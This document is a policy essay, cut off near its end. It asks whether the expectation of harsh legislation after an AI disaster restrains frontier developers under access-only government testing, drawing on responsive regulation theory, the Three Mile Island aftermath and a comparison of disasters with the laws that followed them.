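# Expected Law After an AI Disaster as a Restraint on Frontier Developers

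## What does the claim say, and what must be true for it to hold?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model, some of them let government specialists test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into other people's computer systems. In the United States this is access-only testing, meaning that the arrangement gives the specialists no authority to delay or forbid the release. If they find something alarming and the developer still wants to release the model, why would it listen to them?

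The claim is that a major AI accident would lead to severe new laws for the whole industry, much as many people believe the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 did for nuclear power, and that developers know this and are restrained by it more than by any power governments now hold. If so, testers can do without a veto, because developers already have something to fear from outside the testing arrangement. If the claim is wrong, access-only testing has little behind it except goodwill and publicity.

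### Thirty days and no veto

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. He told agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities so that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) could decide which models count as "covered frontier models". He also told them to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a company could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

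The order declines to authorize mandatory licensing but does not forbid it, although Liu (2026) writes in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that it does. Congress could still create a licence, and section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers unchanged. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has also used other means against a developer, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Liu's description does hold within the testing framework. A company that departs from the framework faces public scrutiny and a possible loss of reputation, but no enforceable punishment.

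Companies were already taking part in government testing before the executive order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the government in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to submit new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, a legal commentary in Mondaq, suggests that participation may prove close to mandatory in practice, since a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and a worse reputation.

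That seems right about handing over a model, but not necessarily about acting on the results. Access under the order comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, and the benchmark is secret, so the public may never learn that a developer ignored a warning, in which case ignoring it would do little damage to the developer's reputation.

A bill now before Congress would add most of what the order leaves out. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, a developer would have to give the NSA access to its model for 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its own deadline, the developer could go ahead. Until a law like this passes, the most the testers can do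 is try to persuade developers.

### Why persuasion might need a severe apex

An influential theory of regulation implies that argument alone will not be enough. Regulators and scholars had long disagreed over whether companies obey the law only under threat of tough sanctions or can be persuaded to. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argued that the answer varies between companies, and often from day to day. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspectors in nursing homes and coal mines. He met managers who obeyed costly rules when the legal risk of ignoring them was close to zero, and managers who cared about the money, and quite often they were the same people.

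Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators use tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates first, gets tough when a company cheats, and forgives it when it starts complying again. They call the general approach responsive regulation. Starting with punishment insults people who meant to comply and makes them resist, while relying only on persuasion encourages everyone else to exploit the regulator.

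The enforcement pyramid puts this advice into practice as a series of escalating sanctions. Most enforcement happens at the broad base, where inspectors persuade. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the licence or temporarily shuts the plant. At the apex, it revokes the licence permanently. These sanctions might suit factories or nursing homes, but a banking regulator would need different ones.

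The threat of closure makes friendly talks between a regulator and a company go better, partly because it discourages stalling. A company that haggles postpones the cost of compliance and may win concessions, so a profit-minded company will haggle unless each refusal brings a harsher response. The threat also matters to companies with no great wish to cheat. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a rough estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, that 20 percent of firms would comply with any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. Bowles thought the other 75 percent would probably comply too, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that self-regulation is less likely without the severe penalties at the top of the enforcement pyramid.

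They also want the regulator to use the apex very seldom, because punishment is expensive, breeds organized resistance, and can drive out better motives. In their example, a taxpayer thinks of a way to cheat, immediately thinks of trouble with the tax office, and then remembers that he is an honest man, all before calculating the odds. If an auditor later treats an honest mistake of his as fraud, the same man will fight to win. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite (2014) describes the intended effect of a tough apex as creating so much pressure to settle matters lower down that the regulator rarely has to use it.

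The evidence that a higher apex works better is thin. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which found a group they call "benign big guns". These agencies had enormous powers, such as the Reserve Bank's power to take over banks, but never or hardly ever used them. This is suggestive, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not measure whether those agencies met their goals any better than the rest. Braithwaite has since argued that where the response at the apex is violent, there are important contexts in which the theory's empirical claims are false.

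A regulator whose only serious sanction is catastrophic may be in a worse position than one with several modest sanctions. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency that can take a television station off the air but can do little else. Using that power is politically impossible for anything short of an extraordinary offence, and because the station knows this, "cooperate or else" loses its force. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* says that regulators with a severe sanction also need, "crucially, a hierarchy of lesser sanctions". Lobel (2025), in *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, likewise treats AI governance as a range of softer and harder tools rather than a simple choice between the two. The testers under Executive Order 14409 are at the base of a pyramid that has no sanctions at the middle or the top.

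### The shadow of hierarchy

Ayres and Braithwaite describe a second pyramid, for whole industries rather than single companies, whose levels are kinds of regulation. The government first leaves an industry to regulate itself. If that goes badly, it makes each company write rules that the state approves and will enforce. Next it sets the rules itself, at first with discretion over punishment and finally with none. Ayres and Braithwaite write that companies often follow their trade association's advice to cooperate because the alternative is a political backlash and perhaps more interventionist regulation. The association may discipline members who free ride on the others' good behaviour.

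Political scientists call this kind of influence the shadow of hierarchy, a phrase they associate with Fritz Scharpf. "Hierarchy" here means state command. Parties that bargain with each other, or an industry that polices itself, will behave differently if a government stands ready to impose an outcome should they fail, even if no official issues an order. Suppose an industry expects a statute twice as costly as a voluntary code available today. It has good reason to adopt the code and keep to it if it believes that the statute will come if the code fails and won't come if the code works. People tend to forget the second condition, but if a company expects harsh law whatever it does, that expectation gives it no reason to behave well.

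### An accident in place of a regulator

Post-disaster law means a statute that a legislature passes because of a major accident. The expectation of such a statute could fill the empty place at the top of the pyramid. If a tester reported a dangerous capability, the developer would fix the model or delay the release because it foresaw that the capability might cause an accident and that Congress might respond with a new law.

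The claim has some merit. Ordinary politics seldom allows a regulator to use a catastrophic sanction, but a disaster changes the politics. A legislature might shut down several leading AI companies after a thousand deaths, while no agency could easily shut down even one over a worrying test result. Severe sanctions are also expensive and make heavy demands on a state, as Braithwaite (2005) points out in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, but this one is cheap because nobody has to build or staff it.

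Uncertainty need not weaken the threat either. Ayres and Braithwaite think regulators can bluff more easily with threats of a stricter regime than with ordinary sanctions, because the costs are larger and the probabilities harder to judge. The threat's effect may ultimately depend on how strong the regulator looks. They discuss Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors, who emphasized the humiliation of a court appearance because the fines were trivial.

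Still, a law of this kind is an unusual apex because no regulator controls it. A tester cannot threaten a developer with an act of Congress or promise to hold Congress back in return for a fix. Tit-for-tat depends on being able to make that promise and keep it.

A post-disaster law also differs from an ordinary sanction because it follows an accident rather than bad conduct. A developer that ignores a warning escapes the penalty if no accident happens. The new law is a shared penalty, meaning that it falls on every company in the industry whichever one caused the accident, so even a careful developer is penalized in full when a rival's model does the harm. This conflicts with the theory the claim borrows from. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a state which keeps punishing people who now comply will lose legitimacy, and with it their voluntary compliance.

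The claim also depends on what the law would contain, which nobody knows. The law might impose a licensing scheme, a moratorium, heavy liability, or only a reporting duty. Some of these would hardly burden a large developer. OpenAI has asked for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models, and The Decoder observed that such a rule would favour large, well-funded companies over cheaper Chinese competitors. A developer that expects a law of that sort has much less to fear from a disaster than the claim requires.

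The expected law also lacks milder penalties for smaller failures. Ayres and Braithwaite work through a case with five grades of offence and only two punishments, both too harsh for the mildest offences, so the regulator has no acceptable way to punish them. Post-disaster law leaves a wider gap because it applies only after a catastrophe, and not after a careless evaluation, a late report or a minor leak, although a catastrophe may begin with a run of such small failures.

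### The four premises

It helps to take the claim apart, because someone who believes one piece of it need not believe the rest. For the whole to hold, four things must be true:

1. Severe law would follow a major AI disaster.
2. Frontier developers expect it to.
3. The expectation improves their safety conduct, and does so more than formal powers do (the fines, orders and licence conditions already available to governments).
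4. It does so early enough to matter.

Different people hold different parts of this claim. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, comes close to the premise that severe law would follow a disaster. It warned that one large AI disaster could set off the kind of public backlash that derailed nuclear power. But a backlash is not the same as a law, and CNAS was urging the government to prevent such an incident and keep its AI Safety Institute, which is different from claiming that the prospect of a backlash already makes companies careful. Ayres and Braithwaite supply the general mechanism by which fear of stricter regulation can change conduct, though the industries they describe feared it as a penalty for failing to cooperate, not as the result of an accident. On the other side, Gottheimer contends that voluntary testing cannot substitute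 for national-security oversight, according to MeriTalk, which leaves little room for the idea that the prospect of future law is enough to restrain developers.

The premise about what would happen after a disaster and the premise about what developers expect can each be true without the other. Fear of severe law could restrain a company, at least for a time, even if no such law would ever be passed. But after one serious accident followed by only a mild law, every developer would see that the fear was unfounded. Conversely, severe law might be all but certain, yet developers might give it no thought or assume that someone else will cause the accident.

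The comparison with formal powers is the most demanding part of the claim, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a precaution costs a developer *c* and lowers the chance of a major accident by *r*. Let *q* be the chance, in the developer's own estimate, that such an accident would bring severe law, and let *L* be what that law would cost the developer. Then, leaving every other motive aside, the expected law justifies the precaution only if

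*r* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

In an invented example, the law would cost the developer $50 billion, the developer sees a 50% chance that it would follow an accident, and a precaution lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution then saves the developer an expected $25 million, which would justify a $10 million round of extra testing but not a delay that loses $500 million in sales. A $30 million fine that the developer was sure to pay for skipping the precaution would give it a stronger incentive than the $50 billion law. Knowing the law's severity is therefore of little use in judging the incentive without the other two numbers. The developer's precautions also do nothing to prevent accidents at other companies, which would bring about the same law.

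The calculation also assumes that a worried company spends its money on safety. The company might instead spend it on lobbyists to lower *q* or *L*, which would leave *r* unchanged. For the claim to hold, enough of the company's response has to go into better testing, tighter security and postponed releases.

The claim also depends on timing. A law passed after a disaster comes too late to prevent that disaster, so any protection against the first one has to come from developers expecting the law. That expectation must influence a developer when it is deciding whether to deploy, when it has the test results, a competitor may be about to deploy first, and it can only guess what a future Congress would do.

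## What happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island?

American nuclear power became more expensive and more tightly regulated after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Congress did little of the tightening, though, and orders for new reactors had collapsed years earlier. The accident is still usually cited as one that crippled an industry through the law that followed it.

### The accident and the harm it did

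At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators failed at one of the two reactors on Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators did not realize that cooling water was escaping, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The operators cut back the emergency water supply because they feared overfilling part of the system, and the core overheated.

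About half the core melted, although nobody knew it at the time. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, reports that engineers first lowered a camera into the core in 1982 and found strong evidence of melting only in 1985. Walker was the NRC's historian, though he says the agency placed no restrictions on him.

The measured harm to health was very small. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The largest dose at the plant's boundary was below 100 millirem, roughly what natural background radiation delivers there in a year. According to Walker, University of Pittsburgh researchers followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant and, through 1998, found virtually no difference between the number of cancers observed and the number expected. But in 1997, Wing and colleagues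 at the University of North Carolina reanalysed data from an earlier study and concluded that the accident had raised rates of leukemia and lung cancer. The earlier study's researchers rejected that conclusion, and most experts still think the effect was slight or nil.

So an accident can change an industry without having many victims. But nuclear power may be a special case. Walker thinks it has a "probably unique" capacity among modern civilian technologies to frighten the public. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-accident at a reactor and the utility's attempt to play it down, had also opened in American cinemas twelve days before the accident. An AI accident that did as little measurable harm might attract much less attention.

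### Who made the new rules

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported on 30 October 1979, seven months after the accident. It thought the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor. It blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and a widespread belief that safe equipment was enough to make a plant safe. It also concluded that the NRC, as then organized, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

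The commission made 44 recommendations, including one to replace the NRC's panel of commissioners with a single administrator. A proposal to recommend a moratorium on new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the members.

Carter's response was milder still. His staff endorsed 38 of the recommendations, but he kept the NRC's panel, gave it a new chairman and proposed to strengthen the chairman's powers. "We do not have the luxury of abandoning nuclear power," he said. Oil prices had risen that year, people worried about gasoline supplies, and most of his advisers thought the country's energy programme needed reactors. A government that depends on an industry has a strong reason to spare it, even after a frightening accident, and predictions of how Washington would treat AI companies after a disaster should account for this.

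The NRC was harder on the industry. It stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences while it worked out what to change, a pause that Carter supported but wanted to end within six months. It ordered better instruments, set stricter licensing standards for senior operators and expanded a programme that stationed its inspectors at plants full time. In August 1980 it announced that it would approve no new operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan. Many of these demands became part of the agency's TMI Action Plan.

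According to Walker, the new requirements added significantly to the cost of plants under construction and in operation. People in the industry feared that a "big shopping list" of hasty rules would kill nuclear power. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment that caused a sudden and permanent increase in the intensity of NRC regulation. They also report that state and local utility commissions, which decide what a utility may charge its customers, began disallowing more of the plants' operating costs, leaving the utilities to bear them.

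The company that had the accident suffered most. The NRC fined it a record $155,000, and would have fined it $725,000 if the law had not capped the amount. The cleanup cost far more, about $1 billion, and took until 1990. The company's shareholders, customers and insurers paid about two-thirds of that cost. The NRC also kept the island's other reactor shut. That reactor was undamaged and had been out of service for refuelling when the accident happened, but it did not run again until October 1985.

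Congress played a smaller part. In July 1979 the Senate three times narrowly defeated proposals to let the NRC draw up emergency plans for states that refused to cooperate. In June 1980 Congress passed an authorization act for the NRC, Public Law 96-295, which raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation and wrote emergency planning into the licensing process. Congress did not ban new reactors or replace the regulator. In 1988 it extended the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much the industry must pay for an accident. AIER (2026), from a free-market think tank, lists that extension among several that "kept federal regulators in charge".

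The severe response to Three Mile Island came mainly from the NRC using powers it already had, so "severe legislation" describes it poorly. A utility might not care whether a costly rule came from Congress or the NRC, but the difference matters a great deal for AI because no federal agency licenses frontier models. After an AI disaster, no official could impose a licensing pause like the one the NRC imposed in 1979. Congress would have to create that power first, and Three Mile Island offers little evidence that it would.

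### Did the accident end reactor building?

Walker's figures for orders by American utilities make the popular account of the accident's effect hard to believe. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) give that account in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*. They write that the United States had a goal of 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, until the accident turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the reactor fleet.

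| Period | Reactors ordered | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–65 | 22 | 2 |
| 1966–68 | 68 | 23 |
| 1971–73 | 106 | 35 |
| 1975–78 | 11 | 3 |

The collapse came after the oil embargo of 1973. Much higher fuel prices drained the utilities' cash, inflation raised the cost of borrowing, and a recession slowed the growth in demand for electricity. Utilities cut back on coal plants too, but they cut back more on nuclear plants because those cost more to build. By late 1975 they had deferred 122 of 191 nuclear projects and cancelled another 9.

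The goal of 1,000 plants was also out of date before the accident. It came from a forecast that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, made in early 1973. Five years later the Department of Energy expected 500 plants at most, and perhaps only about 200. In March 1978 *Business Week* suggested that the industry might collapse within ten years.

The nuclear industry's troubles worsened after the accident. Walker counts 28 plants cancelled by early 1985, some of them nearly finished, and says that new orders had become inconceivable. He blames the cancellations only partly on the accident, and also cites weak demand, high interest rates, cost overruns, protests and some very shoddy construction. The fleet kept growing after 1979 because plants that utilities had ordered before the accident received operating licences into the 1990s.

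Other writers also date the decline earlier. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) calls the idea that the accident was the main turning point a "lay perception" and emphasizes the dismantling of the favourable political and regulatory treatment the industry had enjoyed after 1954. AIER blames activist regulation and subsidies that encouraged utilities to build oversized plants in the 1960s. AIER has an ideological interest in that explanation, but the order figures fit any account in which the trouble began before 1979.

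The accident probably did its financial damage through delay. Benson, in *Three Essays on the Political Economy of Nuclear Power* (2021), studies lead time, the years a plant spends in construction and commissioning, because it strongly affects capital cost. A hypothetical utility that has borrowed $1 billion at 12 percent for a half-built reactor pays $120 million in interest for every year of delay, before it spends anything on the changes the regulator wants. A licensing pause or a late design change can therefore cost far more than any fine the NRC could impose. But lead times were already growing when the accident happened, because utilities had been postponing projects since 1974, so new safety rules do not account for all the later delay.

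The accident most plausibly deepened a slump and made recovery much less likely. When oil prices rose again in 1979, utilities might have reconsidered reactors, but few executives would have dared to after Three Mile Island. The much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986 turned opinion further against nuclear power. In an ABC News–*Washington Post* poll that May, 78 percent of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants, although a majority opposed closing the existing ones.

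The popular account of what happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island may still restrain frontier developers who believe it, even if it is mostly wrong. But better-informed developers, or their lawyers, will notice that Congress was lenient and that existing nuclear plants kept running.

### How the industry policed itself

The utilities moved faster than Congress. Within two weeks of the accident, their chief executives had formed a committee to coordinate a response. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in January 1980, with an annual budget of $11 million from the utilities and plans for a staff of 200. The executives had realized that a serious accident at one plant could ruin every utility, including those that ran their own reactors well. Rees's history of the industry's transformation, *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), takes its title from this predicament.

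INPO sets standards for running a plant, inspects each utility against them, and gives the operators report cards and recommendations. It also collects lessons from incidents so that utilities can learn from one another's mistakes. It relies mostly on peer pressure among executives, which one scholar quoted by Walker called "management by embarrassment". Its early inspections found that senior managers often did not know about safety problems in their own plants, which suggested that putting pressure on them might help.

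Running a plant badly could later mean higher insurance premiums for a utility as well as embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by the utilities it insures. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that INPO's inspections now influence the premium. Trout works for a company that insures AI products and wants governments to make frontier developers buy catastrophe insurance, so he has an interest in this arrangement succeeding.

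The NRC's power over licences reinforced INPO's peer pressure. In 1987 it emerged that operators and shift supervisors at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the plant for two years, and INPO pressed the utility's board until it replaced its top executives. Trout, citing Rees, describes what appears to be the same case and says that INPO brought about the dismissals by leaking damning information to the NRC. Peer pressure worked on this company partly because its peers could turn to the NRC, which had the power to close the plant.

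Rees regards INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. Walker reports that emergency shutdowns, failures of safety systems and workers' radiation exposure all fell consistently across the industry after the mid-1980s. Plants produced power 50–60 percent of the time in the 1970s and 70 percent a decade later. These improvements were not all due to INPO, since the NRC was tightening its own rules in the same years and utilities earn more from a plant that runs reliably.

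Gunningham and Rees (1997), in an article that Trout also cites, argue that a constant threat of more regulation was crucial to keeping the scheme going. Executives' statements at the time support this argument. They wanted better management partly to reduce, in words Walker quotes, the "intrusion of government and prescriptive regulation". Companies improved their conduct because they feared stricter rules, which is an example of the shadow of hierarchy and the best support that the nuclear case gives to the claim about AI.

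But they feared action by an existing regulator, which is quite different from a law that Congress might pass after the next disaster. The NRC had inspectors at the plants and could respond to sleeping operators or a failed drill long before a meltdown. It could also reward good behaviour by leaving a well-run utility alone. These responses are the middle levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which access-only testing of AI models lacks. The nuclear case therefore suggests that the threat of stricter regulation can work when it comes from a regulator with power over licences, but it is much weaker evidence that the threat would work without one.

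Companies that share a reputation have a reason to prevent accidents, but they also have a reason to keep one another's failings quiet. Trout describes a lawsuit by the owner of Three Mile Island against the manufacturer of its reactor. As the case went on, damaging information emerged about the operator's practices and the manufacturer's quality control. Other nuclear utilities pressed the two sides to settle, and they abruptly did.

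### A shared penalty that came before the accident

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators had to carry liability insurance, and the government covered larger losses. In 1975 Congress amended the act so that if one plant's accident caused more damage than its insurance covered, every other operator in the country would have to pay part of the excess. So even before the 1979 accident, each utility had a direct financial stake in the safety of reactors it did not own, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with the claim.

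Nuclear operators had faced an industry-wide penalty since 1975, but it took the accident at Three Mile Island four years later to make them act on it. As Trout points out, they created neither a mutual insurer nor an effective body to regulate themselves until after the accident. If the penalty had been enough to make companies police each other, INPO should have appeared soon after 1975.

Trout's explanation is that the 1975 scheme collected money only after an accident, whereas a mutual charges premiums in advance. That may be part of the reason, but operators were already paying premiums in advance before 1979 to American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies that inspected reactors and charged more for the riskier ones. Trout also thinks a mutual is better at getting companies to act together. But NEIL was created just after the worst accident in the industry's history,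 so we cannot tell from this case whether the new kind of insurer or the shock of the accident made the difference.

The penalty was also small. An operator owed at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, which was unlikely to change how a utility ran a plant worth hundreds of millions. A defender of the claim could fairly say that the 1975 scheme tested a weak shared penalty, and that a law threatening the existence of the whole AI industry would give developers a much stronger reason to be careful.

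I would not rest much on that defence, because the utilities had more to lose than the Price-Anderson charge.

Utilities had known for years that they depended on public acceptance. The trade weekly *Nucleonics Week* had warned in 1963 that without it "there will be no nuclear power". By the mid-1970s the industry faced a national protest movement. One of its leaders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, told television viewers that the risks of a catastrophe outweighed the benefits. Utilities had good reason to expect a fierce public reaction to a serious accident.

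Walker says that the industry and the NRC both regarded a major release of radiation as virtually inconceivable. A severe penalty does little to restrain a company that thinks it will never have to pay. A government-commissioned study in 1975 estimated that serious core damage would occur about once in 20,000 years of operation per reactor. At that rate, a penalty of $1 billion that was certain to follow an accident would justify spending at most $50,000 a year on preventing one at a given reactor. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from insurance premiums that insurers assumed a rate of about one in 400 years, which would justify spending up to $2.5 million a year. A later analysis of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

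There had also been warnings that the operators could have used. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, in a sequence much like the one at Three Mile Island, but an operator stopped the leak in time. That same year the engineer Carlyle Michelson drafted a report on how water levels could mislead operators about the state of the core. The manufacturer and the NRC received drafts but did not act on them. The Kemeny Commission concluded that proper warnings to other plants after Davis-Besse could have prevented the accident. Passing on such warnings became one of the jobs of INPO, which opened about ten months after the accident.

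Frontier developers may be less complacent than the utilities were, since many experts already warn of rare and catastrophic AI accidents. The developers also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, that could in principle do for them what INPO does for nuclear operators. Trout thinks the forum could develop into a system of mutual policing but still has "a very long way to go".

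## How often does a disaster bring a severe law?

Nobody knows how often a disaster brings a severe law, because nobody has a full list of the disasters that might have brought one and didn't. Three Mile Island, after which Congress left most of the tightening of rules to the regulator, is only one case. People tend to cite other cases because a law followed them, which makes the link look stronger than it is. A disaster gives legislators an opportunity to act, and they sometimes use it within months, but often they don't use it at all. The laws they do enact seldom threaten an industry's existence.

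### Why the famous examples mislead

Many strict safety laws were passed after a disaster, but the claim that expected law restrains frontier developers requires that most disasters lead to strict laws. Suppose a country has 200 serious industrial accidents in a century and passes ten strict safety laws, each after a different accident. Only 5% of the accidents led to a strict law, and someone who studied only the ten laws would miss the 190 accidents that didn't.

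The best large study avoids this problem by starting from the disasters, though these were floods, storms and other natural hazards. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covers 85 countries that had signed up to an international plan for reducing disaster risk. Each government scored its own progress on 22 activities from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the change in each country's average score between 2007–11 and 2011–15 with the number of disasters it had suffered in the first period, and with the deaths, economic losses and number of people affected. They measured disasters and their effects relative to the country's own long-run average, since a storm that shocks one country can be routine in another.

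Countries that had suffered more or worse disasters than usual did not improve their policies more than other countries. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative. Because 63 of the 85 countries reported better policy over the period, it would still be easy to find countries that reformed after a terrible flood. Chile and Japan suffered similarly severe disasters by their own past standards, but Chile reported much more improvement.

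The study is limited as evidence about AI because governments graded themselves, the scores cover general preparedness rather than particular statutes, and a flood has no manufacturer for a legislature to punish. An accident caused by a company may well produce more law. Still, the finding is a good reason to doubt that a bad enough event forces governments to act. Nohrstedt and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that governments might not act because recovery uses up the money and leaders who want to restore order may reaffirm existing policies.

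### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda a focusing event. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why such an event is rarely enough by itself to change policy. In Kingdon's account, problems, proposals and political conditions, such as the public mood and election results, develop more or less separately. Experts and campaigners work on their favourite proposals for years. Occasionally a problem becomes urgent when a proposal is available and politicians have reason to act, and Kingdon calls this a policy window. It usually closes soon, as attention moves elsewhere or people decide the government has done enough.

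A disaster is therefore most useful to people who already have a bill. They need only persuade legislators that the bill is related to the disaster, without showing that the bill would have prevented it.

The kind of disaster also matters. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares the politics that follow different kinds of disaster. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did highly visible damage, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The Three Mile Island accident had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarized.

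On this account, an AI accident that killed people or blacked out a city would be more likely to lead to a law than one that corrupted databases or stole secrets. The odds would also depend on whether the parties had already taken fixed positions on AI. But we can't be sure from Birkland's contrast whether a given accident will lead to a law. In 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster killed eleven workers and spilled far more oil than the *Exxon Valdez* had, and Congress passed no comparable safety law.

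### Eight disasters compared

The table below lists five disasters that were followed by a significant federal law and three that were followed by weak legislation or none. Because these cases are a selection, the ratio of five to three does not show how often disasters lead to significant laws. The table counts months from the accident, or from when the American public learned of the harm, to the president's signature.

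| Disaster and harm | Law and time taken | Was a draft ready? | Who bore the burden? | Later loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937: over 100 deaths | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938; 8 months | Yes, from 1933 | All makers of new drugs | None comparable; Congress tightened the law in 1962 |
| Thalidomide, known in the US by July 1962: thousands of children harmed, mostly abroad | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, 1962; 3 months | Yes, from 1961 | All drug makers | A 1997 law allowed approval on one good trial plus supporting evidence |
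| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989: about 11 million gallons of oil spilled | Oil Pollution Act, 1990; 17 months | Yes, after a fourteen-year logjam | Tanker owners and the oil industry | No major repeal, but the switch to double hulls ran until 2015 |
| Enron, bankrupt in 2001: investors' and employees' savings lost | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002; 8 months | Many of its parts | Public companies and their auditors | Exemptions for smaller and newly listed companies, 2010 and 2012 |
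| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19: 346 deaths in two crashes | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, 2020; 26 months from the first crash | No, Congress wrote it afterwards | Aircraft makers, chiefly Boeing | A deadline lifted for two MAX models, 2022 |
| *Deepwater Horizon*, 2010: 11 deaths and a vast spill | No major drilling safety law; a 2012 act sent penalty money to the Gulf states | A House bill within 4 months | Mainly BP, over $60 billion | The regulator relaxed its own 2016 drilling rule in 2019 |
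| Equifax, 2017: data on about 147 million people stolen | Free credit freezes, 2018; 8 months; no general data security law | Yes, several | Mainly Equifax, at least $575 million in a settlement | None of note |
| East Palestine, 2023: toxic derailment and evacuation | None after 46 months | Yes, within weeks | Mainly Norfolk Southern, through settlements | No law to loosen |

The drug laws are the best historical support for the premise that severe law would follow a disaster. A Tennessee company had dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing whether the mixture was safe. No law required such a test. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the product only because the label misleadingly called it an "elixir," which was supposed to contain alcohol. Within a year of the deaths, Congress passed the 1938 act, which required a company to submit evidence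 of a new drug's safety before selling it. The act also let the agency keep the drug off the market, a power that access-only testing lacks.

Thalidomide is a stranger case because existing law had already allowed an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, to keep the drug off the American market. News of the near disaster still revived a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver that had begun largely as an attack on drug prices. Congress dropped most of the price measures and required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. A near miss can evidently be enough to bring a severe law, at least when the harm has happened in another country and newspapers can print photographs of it.

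None of the five laws came close to shutting down an industry. They made companies prove more, build differently or pay for more checks, and the companies mostly kept selling drugs, shipping oil and issuing shares. A frontier developer that feared a similar law would expect slower releases and higher costs. That might be enough to frighten some developers, especially if investors had paid for rapid growth, but it is much less severe than the ruin people have in mind when they mention nuclear power.

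Strong existing law may explain why the two oil disasters had different results. By 2010 the government could already make BP pay under the Oil Pollution Act and other laws. The Interior Department could write new rules and halt deepwater drilling, which it did for several months. The House passed a bill that July, but the Senate never voted on it. If existing powers relieved the pressure for a new law, AI developers may have more to fear than oil companies did in 2010, because a government with few powers over AI could do less to satisfy an angry public without new legislation.

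The Equifax breach is the more worrying precedent for people who accept the claim. It affected nearly half the country, but people could not see it, and most could not tell whether it had harmed them. Within two months of the breach's disclosure, Congress had repealed a rule that would have made it easier for consumers to bring class actions against financial companies. Congress made credit freezes free the next year, in a law mainly intended to relax banking regulation. It might respond in much the same way if an AI model helped criminals steal data on a large scale.

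### Enron and East Palestine

The collapse of Enron and the train derailment in East Palestine each left victims frightened or ruined, and each led to hearings and bills with bipartisan support. Congress passed a law eight months after Enron's collapse but has not passed one in the nearly four years since the derailment.

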